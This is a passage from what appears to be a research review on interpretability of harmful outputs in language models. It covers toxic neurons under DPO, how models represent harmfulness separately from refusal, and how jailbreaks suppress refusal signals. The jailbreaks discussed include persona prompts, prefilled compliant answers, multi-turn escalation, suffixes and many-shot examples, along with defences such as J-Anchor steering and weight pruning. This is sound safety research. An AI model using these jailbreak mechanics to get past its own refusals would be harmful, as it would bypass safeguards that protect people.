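They supported this by choosing seven toxic neurons in the trained model and multiplying the vectors that detect their input by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level. But this also makes each neuron roughly ten times as active whenever its input matches. The result therefore shows that seven neurons can produce this much toxicity when they are made far more active, but not that they produced it in the original model or that DPO removed it by making them less active.

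### Comparing the toxic neurons with the full effect of training

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works by quieting toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO, then set only the toxic neurons in the original models to their average activations in the trained versions. If quieting these neurons explained the effect of DPO, this should have made the original models about as non-toxic as the trained ones.

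They identified toxic neurons in two ways. One set contained neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic word, and the other contained the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe. The share of DPO's effect that a patch reproduces is

$$\frac{\text{original toxicity}-\text{patched toxicity}}{\text{original toxicity}-\text{toxicity after DPO}}.$$

For the 59 neurons with toxic words in GPT-2 Medium, this share is $(0.545-0.479)/(0.545-0.210)=0.066/0.335$, or 19.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, only three neurons qualified, and patching them gave $0.001/0.243$, or 0.4%. Because 0.001 is the smallest change visible in the rounded published figures, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%.

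| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original toxicity | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Neurons with toxic words | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Share of effect from patching them | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share from patching the top 256 | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

Even the larger sets explain less than a quarter of the effect. Lee and colleagues happened to study the model in which toxic neurons matter most.

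The 256 neurons are about 0.1% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B but reproduce 2.5% of the effect, roughly 23 times their proportional share. In GPT-2 Medium, the ratio is about 90. Searching for neurons that write toxic words therefore finds unusually influential ones, but together they account for only a small part of the change in behaviour.

### Four groups that cover half the network

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity changed during training. Let $m_i$ be a neuron's average activation, $v_i$ its output vector and $w$ the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The reduction is

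$$\Delta_i=(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}})\cdot w .$$

Training can reduce toxicity by changing a neuron whose output vector points away from toxicity. In these models, a neuron that matches its input poorly often has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of its output. For example, if $v\cdot w=-2$ for such a neuron, an activation of −0.10 contributes $+0.20$ to toxicity. If training raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution drops to $+0.10$.

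Yang and colleagues sort the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups by the direction of the output vector and the sign of the original activation. The last column gives each group's share of these neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

| Output vector | Original activation | Change that reduces toxicity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Activation falls | 28.8% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative | 21.3% |
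| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises | 21.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises towards zero | 28.6% |

Patching all four groups reproduced about 94% of DPO's effect in Gemma-2-2B and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Patching the neurons with a negative $\Delta_i$ instead made all four models more toxic. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity rose from 0.488 to 0.686. This is good evidence that the calculated contributions are related to the models' behaviour.

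The four groups are not very informative in themselves, because every neuron that reduces toxicity by this measure must belong to one of them. Together they contain about 124,000 of the 240,000 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B. The directions in the third column also follow almost automatically, since the output vectors barely change and $\Delta_i$ must be positive. The informative result is that approaching the full effect requires such a large and varied set of neurons.

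In Gemma-2-2B, a search for toxic words would miss neurons that substantially affect toxicity. Patching the neurons with toxic output vectors and positive activations lowered toxicity only from 0.488 to 0.470. Also patching the neurons with non-toxic vectors and negative activations lowered it to 0.337. Some of these non-toxic vectors promote swear words when their sign is reversed, but an ordinary vocabulary readout wouldn't show this. Similarly, a search for SAE features that are active on harmful words can't find a feature whose inactivity allows harmful text through.

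The patch may not have worked as Yang and colleagues describe it. They say it fixes each neuron at a constant average, which would also remove the neuron's normal variation from token to token. Doing this to half of a model's neurons should badly damage its predictions, yet their measure of prediction error hardly changed. The code may instead shift each activation by the average change. If the activations really were constant, the lost variation could explain some of the reduction for the four groups. But small sets of toxic neurons would have lost their variation too, and patching them had little effect.

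### How tiny changes add up

Yang and colleagues also reproduced the effect of DPO without training. They chose 55% of the neurons, favouring those most aligned with toxicity, and changed each neuron's activation by 1% in whichever direction reduced its contribution to toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell to 0.216, compared with 0.245 after DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia text matched the originals somewhat less well.

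Changing each neuron by 1% can have a large effect if the changes all push in the same direction and the neurons' original contributions mostly cancel. Suppose that each of 130,000 neurons contributes one unit, towards or away from toxicity at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{130{,}000}\approx 360$ units. If every neuron then changes by 0.01 units in the same direction, the total moves by 1,300 units. Real contributions vary in size and aren't independent, but the principle is the same.

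An effect like this does not have the kind of location that a search for harmful features assumes. Testing neurons one at a time would suggest that almost none of them matter.

### Reducing toxicity and producing it

Yang and colleagues' main comparison concerns how DPO reduces toxicity, which may have little to do with what produces it. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, so it may spread small corrections across many neurons even if a few were responsible for the toxic text.

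*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) bears more directly on production because it changes neurons' activations while the model is writing. It reports that amplifying toxic neurons quickly made the text more toxic, but suppressing them lowered toxicity by less than 0.08. Amplifying these neurons is therefore enough to produce toxic text, though most of the toxicity doesn't depend on them. Das and colleagues have tested only amplification, so the same could be true of their features.

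*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) proposes that toxicity lies in several directions that many layers share. Toxic directions from some neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3 are almost identical, while others differ, which fits this proposal. Adding a toxic direction from a middle layer also made vectors in early and late layers decode to toxic words. This is weaker evidence, because a large enough multiple of any direction that the final matrix maps to toxic words would have that effect, whether or not those layers use the direction.

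The distributed pattern may also depend on the training method. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO. A small extra network predicts from a token's internal vector whether the token belongs to a toxic continuation, and training changes the language model until that prediction becomes difficult. Under both REPO and DPO, the neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity changed most, but the changes in the most toxic neurons were much larger under REPO.

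This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and its change in activation under DPO (0.004 in Gemma-2-2B). But their correlation accounts for the direction of each change, while Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measure only its size. If one toxic neuron's activation rises by 0.3 and another's falls by 0.3, the average change is zero but the average size is 0.3. Both results can be true if DPO changes strongly aligned neurons more than others but not consistently in one direction.

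REPO's effect was also harder to undo in GPT-2 Medium. An automated attack designed to recover removed behaviour raised toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660 after DPO, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 after REPO. On Gemma 2B, the same attack had little effect after either method. REPO's larger changes to toxic neurons might explain the difference in GPT-2, but REPO also changes the weights more overall. Patching only the toxic neurons to their values after REPO would show how much of REPO's effect comes from them.

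Toxic language should be an unusually easy case for methods that start from words, because particular words often make a text toxic. Yang and colleagues built a toxicity direction from the vectors of five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace". Using this direction instead of the probe to choose and adjust neurons lowered the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B to 0.250, almost the same as DPO. Other harmful text depends less on particular words. Instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house can consist entirely of ordinary words, so neurons or features that promote criminal vocabulary may explain even less about how a model writes them.

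## Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. In the second case, its harmfulness signal could be as strong as when it refuses, so finding where the model represents harm would not explain why it answered.

### Two positions at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two different tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because a chat model's input format adds fixed markers after the request. Both tokens can attend to the entire request. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the markers, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggests that refusal forms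 partly at the markers.

At each position, the researchers built two reference clusters of vectors, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the vectors of requests that the model handled wrongly.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
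| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The vectors group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. The last request token was the only nearby position tested where the vectors grouped by harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The later position might also represent harm, but incorrectly. If the model misclassified a harmful request as harmless, it would answer the request, and the vector would fall in the harmless cluster. They used steering to decide between these explanations.

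Their harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster averages at the last request token, and their refusal direction comes from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give these examples:

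| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that a cake could cause harm. If the direction only promoted refusal words, adding it should have made "No" more likely, so this answer is good evidence that the direction does something else.

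The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so a direction that promotes refusal words would leave the cake answer of "No" unchanged, regardless of its effect on the model's judgement. The same direction changes the bomb answer to "No", which literally means that a bomb could not cause harm. In a discussion of the results, the researchers say that the direction mostly makes the model produce refusal tokens, which may differ from deciding not to answer. Asking the model to reply "A" or "B" would remove this ambiguity.

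The steering result also holds better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and found that a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. However, in a run with matched steering strength and a random-direction control, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies in Llama and even pushed them towards "safe".

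Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. Shah and colleagues found that their 55 harm directions almost collapsed into one, which is nearly the opposite result for harm, though they measured attention outputs at every token. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a direction for "burglary" may lead to features specific to burglary, while the features that control refusal are shared by all kinds of harm and have no special connection to that word.

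### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Some jailbreaks work as the clusters suggest. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of these prompts. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed how it represented their harmfulness.

*HARC* found a more varied pattern in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Requests reworded by another model suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal direction, and the model still complied. So a jailbreak can suppress the model's recognition of harm, and a refusal signal at the end of the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal.

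The harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in some late layers. A direction computed in the middle of the model may therefore mix the two.

*HARC* also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the response. For the persona and rewording attacks, both became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer. The paper concludes that the model recognises harmful content while generating it. But the response-side harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful continuations with benign ones, so it may partly detect harmful words the model has just written.

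Removing a model's refusals doesn't seem to remove its ability to recognise harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless instructions in 12 models, including base models and models with their refusal direction removed. The mean AUROC, the probability that a random harmful instruction scores above a random harmless one, was 0.982. This supports the suspicion that Prosvirnin and colleagues' uncensored model scored low more because it lacked refusal words than because it failed to represent danger. However, high separability is weak evidence that a model represents meaning, because Schwarz's word-counting classifier also did well.

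### J-Anchor's directions from word lists

J-Anchor is the fullest test so far of safety directions that researchers built from words. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied DPO) start with their lists of refusal words and of words for judging a request as harmful. Let $W_U[\mathcal{V}_S]$ contain the output vectors of the words in list $S$, one per row, and let $\bar w$ be the average output vector over the whole vocabulary. They first subtract that average from every row, which removes what all words have in common:

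$$\bar U_S = W_U[\mathcal{V}_S]-\mathbf{1}\bar w^{\top}.$$

They then use the Jacobian lens to map the result back to layer $\ell$:

$$M_S^{\ell}=J_\ell^{\top}\,\bar U_S^{\top}.$$

Each column of $M_S^{\ell}$ is now a direction in the residual stream for one listed word. The last step is a singular value decomposition, $M_S^{\ell}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular axes $u_1,u_2,\dots$, in order of how much of the word directions they account for. Axis $i$ accounts for the share

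$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the matching entry on the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

Suppose a list has only two words, with directions $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their squared lengths add up to 20. The first axis, $(1,0)$, captures what the words share and accounts for 18 of the 20, or 90%. The second, $(0,1)$, captures how they differ. Yang and colleagues keep enough refusal axes to reach 90%, but only one axis for harmfulness. The decomposition leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary, so they turn each one to point towards the average of its list.

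The score on an axis is the calibrated cosine described earlier, so 0 is the average for benign text and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

### Refusal fades faster than recognition

J-Anchor is meant to stop attacks in which someone supplies the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Yang and colleagues tracked both signals through 572 such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, of which 383 succeeded. The table gives mean scores in layer 19.

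| Signal | Attack | Start of supplied text | End of supplied text | Model's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal signal falls almost to its baseline, while the harmfulness signal stays above its baseline. The paper places the return to baseline at the end of the supplied text, but in this layer the refusal score is still 0.72 there and gets close to zero only in the continuation. A harmfulness score of 1.15 is more useful as an average than for flagging a single answer, because about one in eight benign scores would exceed it if they follow a bell curve.

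The last column is partly circular. The refusal list contains "sorry" and "cannot", so a model writing a refusal will score high because of the words it is about to produce.

The scores at the start are more informative, because the supplied text is the same for every request and the model hasn't written anything yet. Harmfulness scores were nearly identical for attacks that went on to succeed and those that failed (1.55 and 1.56), but refusal scores already differed (1.57 and 2.16). Just before the supplied text, harmfulness was slightly higher in the successful attacks (3.80 against 3.38), so at least in this layer, a stronger harmfulness signal did not protect the model. The refusal scores of the two groups overlapped considerably, so they don't reliably predict the outcome of an individual attack either.

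### Pushing refusal back up

J-Anchor records the model's scores just before the supplied text begins. If they are low, it treats the request as safe and does nothing. Otherwise, it sets a target for each refusal axis $i$,

$$z_i^{*}=\rho\,\max(z_{R,i},\,z_H),$$

where $z_{R,i}$ is the recorded refusal score on that axis, $z_H$ is the recorded harmfulness score and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At later tokens, it adds enough of each refusal axis to make up any shortfall:

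$$\tilde h=h+\lVert h\rVert\sum_i s_i\,[z_i^{*}-z_i]_+\,u_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the current score, $s_i$ is the benign standard deviation, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ when positive and 0 otherwise. While the model generates text, J-Anchor corrects an axis only if its score has dropped below the recorded score.

Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal, but the target is well above the original level. On Llama, the recorded refusal score averages 3.55 in the attacks that failed, and $\rho$ is 3, so a typical target would be nearly 11. The results show that a strong push towards refusal stops these attacks, but not that returning the signal to its original level would be enough.

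When supplied with a short opening, the three main models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B) produced harmful completions for 54–89% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. J-Anchor reduced the rate to at most 3.8%. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the highest rate was 5.0%. Refusals of safe requests rose by at most about five percentage points.

The most useful comparison replaces the refusal axes with other directions. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT completions that were harmful, first with a short supplied opening and then with 500 tokens of supplied text.

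| Model | No defence | Random directions | Refusal words, logit lens | Contrasted prompts | Refusal words, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 / 90.4 | 49.5 / 80.5 | 25.2 / 79.9 | 1.3 / 4.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 / 92.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 / 91.7 | 45.4 / 59.1 | 8.3 / 31.9 | 1.0 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 / 90.7 | 34.5 / 53.0 | 4.8 / 13.7 | 4.8 / 17.9 | 3.8 / 11.5 |

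On Gemma 4, random directions did almost as well as the refusal axes and better than the logit lens, so the low rate on that model is not evidence that refusal directions are special. A push of this size may garble Gemma's answers, and garbled answers count as harmless, just as refusals do.

Random directions were much less effective on the other three models, so the choice of direction matters there. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each random direction uses its own recorded score, which may not produce a push of the same length, although Yang and colleagues call the random pushes equal in magnitude.

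The Jacobian lens clearly improved on the logit lens on Llama. With 500 tokens of supplied text, the logit-lens directions did no better than random ones, although they came from the same refusal words as the Jacobian-lens directions. On Qwen3-8B, the two lenses gave similar results.

Directions computed from contrasted prompts came close to J-Anchor without a word list. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average vector for benign prompts from the average for harmful ones, using vectors from just before the model's reply. On Llama, the two methods differed by 0.3 points with a short opening, or one request out of 313, and by about 13 requests with 500 tokens. The contrasted-prompt version had only one direction per layer, but its settings were chosen partly on the benchmarks used to test it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of starting from words. The contrast also mixes harmfulness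 with refusal, because the model normally refuses the harmful prompts and answers the benign ones.

### What J-Anchor reveals about recognition

J-Anchor uses the harmfulness axis only to decide whether to push and how strongly, not to set the direction of the push. Without the harmfulness score in the target, harmful completions after 500 supplied tokens rose from at most 1% to 9–24% on Qwen3.5-4B, and from at most 2.5% to 31–44% on Llama. This suggests that a recognition signal can help a defence even when the model fails to act on it. But removing the score can only lower the targets, so the weaker push may explain much of the change. Raising $\rho$ to compensate would test this.

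J-Anchor depends on the model recognising harm at the start, and in some attacks that recognition is missing. J-Anchor activated in 84 of 100 conversations where an attacker approached a harmful request gradually over several turns and then supplied 500 tokens of the answer. Only one of those 84 ended in a harmful response, compared with 13 of the 16 where it never activated.

When Yang and colleagues applied J-Anchor to every request, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%, although refusals of safe requests hardly increased. The intervention must therefore do something besides cause refusals. Counting how many blocked attacks end in a coherent refusal would show how much this other effect matters for harmful requests.

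### A later layer can reverse a refusal

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found the same gap between recognition and refusal without using steering. They studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One such version of Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 41.7% of the prompts in a jailbreak collection, compared with 8.3% for the original. Running the skipped layers while the model read the prompt reduced this to 9.6%, but running them only while it wrote the answer reduced it to just 36.4%. So much of what determines the response seems to happen before the model writes its first word.

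Probes trained on the final prompt token at each layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 by layer 16. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe classified the prompt as dangerous and the model still gave a harmful answer.

The researchers then had the model process prompts with and without a single later layer. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when layer 21 ran and complied when it didn't. Information passes upwards through the layers, so this change can't affect the probe's reading at layer 16. The reading was the same whether the model refused or complied.

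Such reversals were rare. Skipping a later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in 6 combinations of prompt and layer, and left 170 refusals unchanged. Running a missing layer produced one change in the other direction. The affected prompts may already have been close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where many small disturbances could change the answer. The six cases show that recognising harm at layer 16 doesn't determine the outcome, but they don't show that layer 21 or any other layer usually does.

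Skipping a layer may also have disrupted recognition in later layers. Li and Harris could check this by applying a probe after the skipped layer. If the probe could detect harm just as well there, skipping the layer would have affected only what the model did with that information.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the final vector at layer 16 of a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws with the vector from a request about exploiting them. The model first wrote that it couldn't provide tutorials, then explained how to repair the flaws. A random vector of the same length didn't produce the initial refusal. This is only one example, but it suggests that replacing a vector can transfer some of the tendency to refuse without transferring the task.

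### How much refusal depends on recognition

Recognising harm and refusing it are partly separate processes. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson patched parts of the internal vectors between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. Patching only 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore appears to use a narrow harm signal and little of the broader moral content. However, with only 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

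In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions hardly changed it. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction left moral judgements almost unchanged. A feature for recognising wrongdoing could therefore affect refusal strongly in one model and very little in another.

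### Features found at harmful words

A token-based search will most likely find a feature that recognises harm. The aligned tokens are mainly in the words of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the representation of harmfulness. In chat models, they found the representation of refusal a few tokens later, at markers that contain no harmful words. A feature that is active at "unnoticed" could be equally active whether the model refuses the question about the neighbour's house or answers it in detail. It might therefore be a reliable sign of danger without explaining why the model gave an unsafe answer.

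If the features that Das and colleagues selected represent harm as Zhao and colleagues' direction does, amplifying them by steering a chat model should cause more refusals and lower harm scores. Das and colleagues found rises in harm scores in the base model, where the link between harm and refusal may be weaker. But they didn't count falls, which amplifying a feature for recognising harm would cause.

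The four kinds of request that Zhao and colleagues compared would help to sort the selected features in a chat model into recognition features and refusal features. A recognition feature should be active on harmful requests even when the model answers them, and inactive on harmless ones that it refuses. A refusal feature should show the reverse. The measurements would have to cover both the last token of the request and the markers after it, or the search would miss many refusal features.

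A recognition feature could still contribute to a harmful answer by supplying its subject, since a model can hardly give advice on burglary without representing burglary in some form. Ablating the feature during a successful jailbreak would test this. If the answer lost detail or drifted to another topic, the feature was contributing to it; otherwise, the feature was probably detecting the harm but wasn't needed to produce the answer.

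## Finding what produces harmful text without starting from words

A search for what produces harmful text can start from the model's output instead of words in the prompt. The experimenter changes many components, regardless of what they respond to, and selects those whose changes alter the model's behaviour. This can find components that a token-based search would miss. But it needs a measure of harmful behaviour, and with a poor measure, the experimenter may select the wrong components.

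### Swapping activations between paired prompts

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) use causal mediation analysis, a form of patching that estimates how much of a prompt's effect on the output passes through one component. They pair harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless versions in which another model has replaced a few keywords. In a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, "bomb" becomes "book". They run both prompts, then rerun the harmful one with one component's activations taken from the harmless run.

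Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ be the model's next-token probabilities after the two prompts, and $P_M$ the probabilities after the harmful prompt when component $M$ has its harmless activations. The indirect effect of $M$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(M)=\lVert P_{\text{harm}}-P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1-\lVert P_M-P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over the vocabulary. A positive value means that the swap brought the output closer to the model's output for the harmless prompt. Suppose that the model chooses among only three tokens:

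| Next token | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt | Harmful prompt after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Sorry" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "First" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The distance from the harmless output is 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.4 before the swap and 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8 after it, so the indirect effect is 0.6.

In this example, the swap makes the model more likely to comply with the harmful request, so the component was contributing to refusal. Ganguli and Moraffah nevertheless interpret a positive effect as a contribution to harmful behaviour. If the model complied with both prompts, the formula would mostly measure the difference between their topics. A positive effect shows that a component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts, which could be harm, refusal or topic.

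The experiments covered six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The largest positive effects were in late MLP blocks, at about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.15 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.05 or less in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention blocks had effects near zero. The paper concludes that harmful generation arises mainly in the MLP blocks.

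Attention must still contribute whenever the swapped keyword isn't the last token, because only attention can move information from that keyword to later positions. If several attention blocks carry the same information, swapping any one of them will change little.

Ganguli and Moraffah also swapped whole layers and found effects near zero in the middle of the models and below zero in the last layer. The intervention they describe can't produce this pattern. If every vector leaving a layer came from the harmless run, and the two prompts had the same number of tokens, all later computation would match the harmless run, so the indirect effect would be at its maximum at every layer, including the last. The code must do something else, perhaps inserting activations from one layer into another, as some of the heatmap descriptions suggest. Ganguli and Moraffah attribute the negative values to a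 gate in the last layer that acts on a refusal signal, but a mismatched swap could disturb the output without any gate.

Ganguli and Moraffah examine only one pair token by token, and it casts more doubt on the measure. After the prompt about making a bomb, the most likely next token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "calor". Swapping layer 22 or 24 changed it to "shelter", and swapping the last layer changed it to "shell". Ganguli and Moraffah interpret these changes as a bypass of the model's safeguards, but none of the tokens begins a refusal or a set of instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model was completing a noun, as in "bomb calorimeter", "bomb shelter" and "bombshell".

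They also swapped very small parts of each MLP block's output, for example two adjacent numbers at a time. The average effects were around $10^{-4}$, and in most models no layer stood out significantly. They infer from this that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but the averages can't show that. If a block's effect of 0.15 came from 1,024 such pairs, the average would be about 0.00015 whether one pair carried all of it or every pair carried an equal share. If anything, the lack of significant effects from individual parts is what one would expect if the overall effect were widely distributed.

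### Which part of the prompt matters

Ganguli and Moraffah next divided each prompt into four equal parts and swapped activations at particular positions.

| Source of the harmless activations | Where they were inserted | Indirect effect in the final quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The same token | High |
| A whole quarter | The same quarter | Slightly higher at its peak |
| One token | Every position in its quarter | Much lower |
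| A whole quarter, combined | One token | About the same as for one token |

The effects were much smaller in the other three quarters. Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that the end of a prompt often supplies context, such as "in a video game", that makes a harmful request seem harmless. None of the pairs they print ends with such context.

The setup itself would favour the final quarter. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector at the last position, so a swap there in a late layer affects the output almost directly. Swapping tokens before the first changed keyword has no effect, because their vectors are identical in both runs. This is true of "kill" in the questions about a person and a Python process, and of the whole first quarter in most of the printed pairs. These identical vectors would produce the same lack of effect at the start in any model, safe or unsafe, though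 Ganguli and Moraffah propose that it could explain why adversarial prefixes succeed.

They conclude from the third row of the table that no single token carries the full effect. This may be true, but the row is weak evidence for it, because copying one token's vector across a quarter also puts it in the wrong places. For example, one pair of prompts asks how to teach children to "access and use" either firearms or computers. The model predicts its next token from the vector at "firearms", and copying the vector for "use" over the end of the prompt would replace that vector with one for a different word. This would disturb the output even if the last token alone carried the whole effect.

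In the first two rows, replacing a single vector in its original position had nearly as large a peak effect as replacing the entire quarter, which suggests that one token can account for most of the effect.

### One token as an entry point

This seems to conflict with the central result of Das and colleagues, who write that "a single prompt token is a sufficient entry point" for finding the features responsible for harmful behaviour. But both papers could be right, since a token can be an entry point without carrying the effect.

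Suppose that a feature found at "unnoticed", in the question about getting into a neighbour's house, is also active at "away" and at the final question mark. That one token is enough to find the feature, but replacing the vector there might leave the answer unchanged, because the feature remains active at the other two positions. Conversely, replacing the vector at the question mark might change the whole answer, although nobody searching for harmful words would start there.

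Ganguli and Moraffah change the model's state at a position in the prompt. Das and colleagues use a position only to choose which features to amplify, so their result does not show how much the token at that position contributed to the original answer.

However, Das and colleagues go further in their conclusion, stating that one concept-aligned token is enough to manipulate the model towards harmfulness. This would conflict with Ganguli and Moraffah's conclusion, but the steering experiment doesn't support it, since that experiment changed the output by amplifying the features. They could test the stronger claim by replacing the vector at the best-aligned token with one from the harmless rewrite they already have, then scoring the complete answer. Repeating this for all the aligned tokens would show how much of the effect one token leaves out.

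### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) score complete answers instead of the next token. They use pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, to find which weights a model needs to write harmful text.

They first collect harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests from a version of the model with its refusals removed. The loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of such an answer, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. Each weight $W$ gets the score

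$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

averaged over the answers. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by approximately $-I(W)$. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, for example, its score is −0.1, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1. The most negative scores therefore belong to the weights that contribute most to the harmful answers.

Many of those weights may be needed for writing in general, so Orgad and colleagues compute a second set of scores on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and keep every weight that ranks high there, whether its score is positive or negative. They prune the rest, which make up about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

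They test the pruned models mainly on HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, using jailbreaks that get past ordinary refusals. The StrongREJECT grader scores each answer from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Model | Original score | Pruned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically optimised suffix | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.281 | 0.002 |
| Translation with a role-play prompt | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.337 | 0.002 |
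| 256 invented examples of compliance | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.286 | 0.021 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Further training on harmless data | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 |
| Refusals removed, harmful opening supplied | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Refusals can't explain a low score under that attack, so it is the most direct test of whether the model can still write harmful text, and the pruned Llama kept about half of its original score. On AdvBench requests set aside for choosing the pruning settings, pruning could lower Llama's score under the same attack by 97%, if a loss of up to ten percentage points in trivia accuracy was allowed. The selected weights evidently matter less for requests from a new source.

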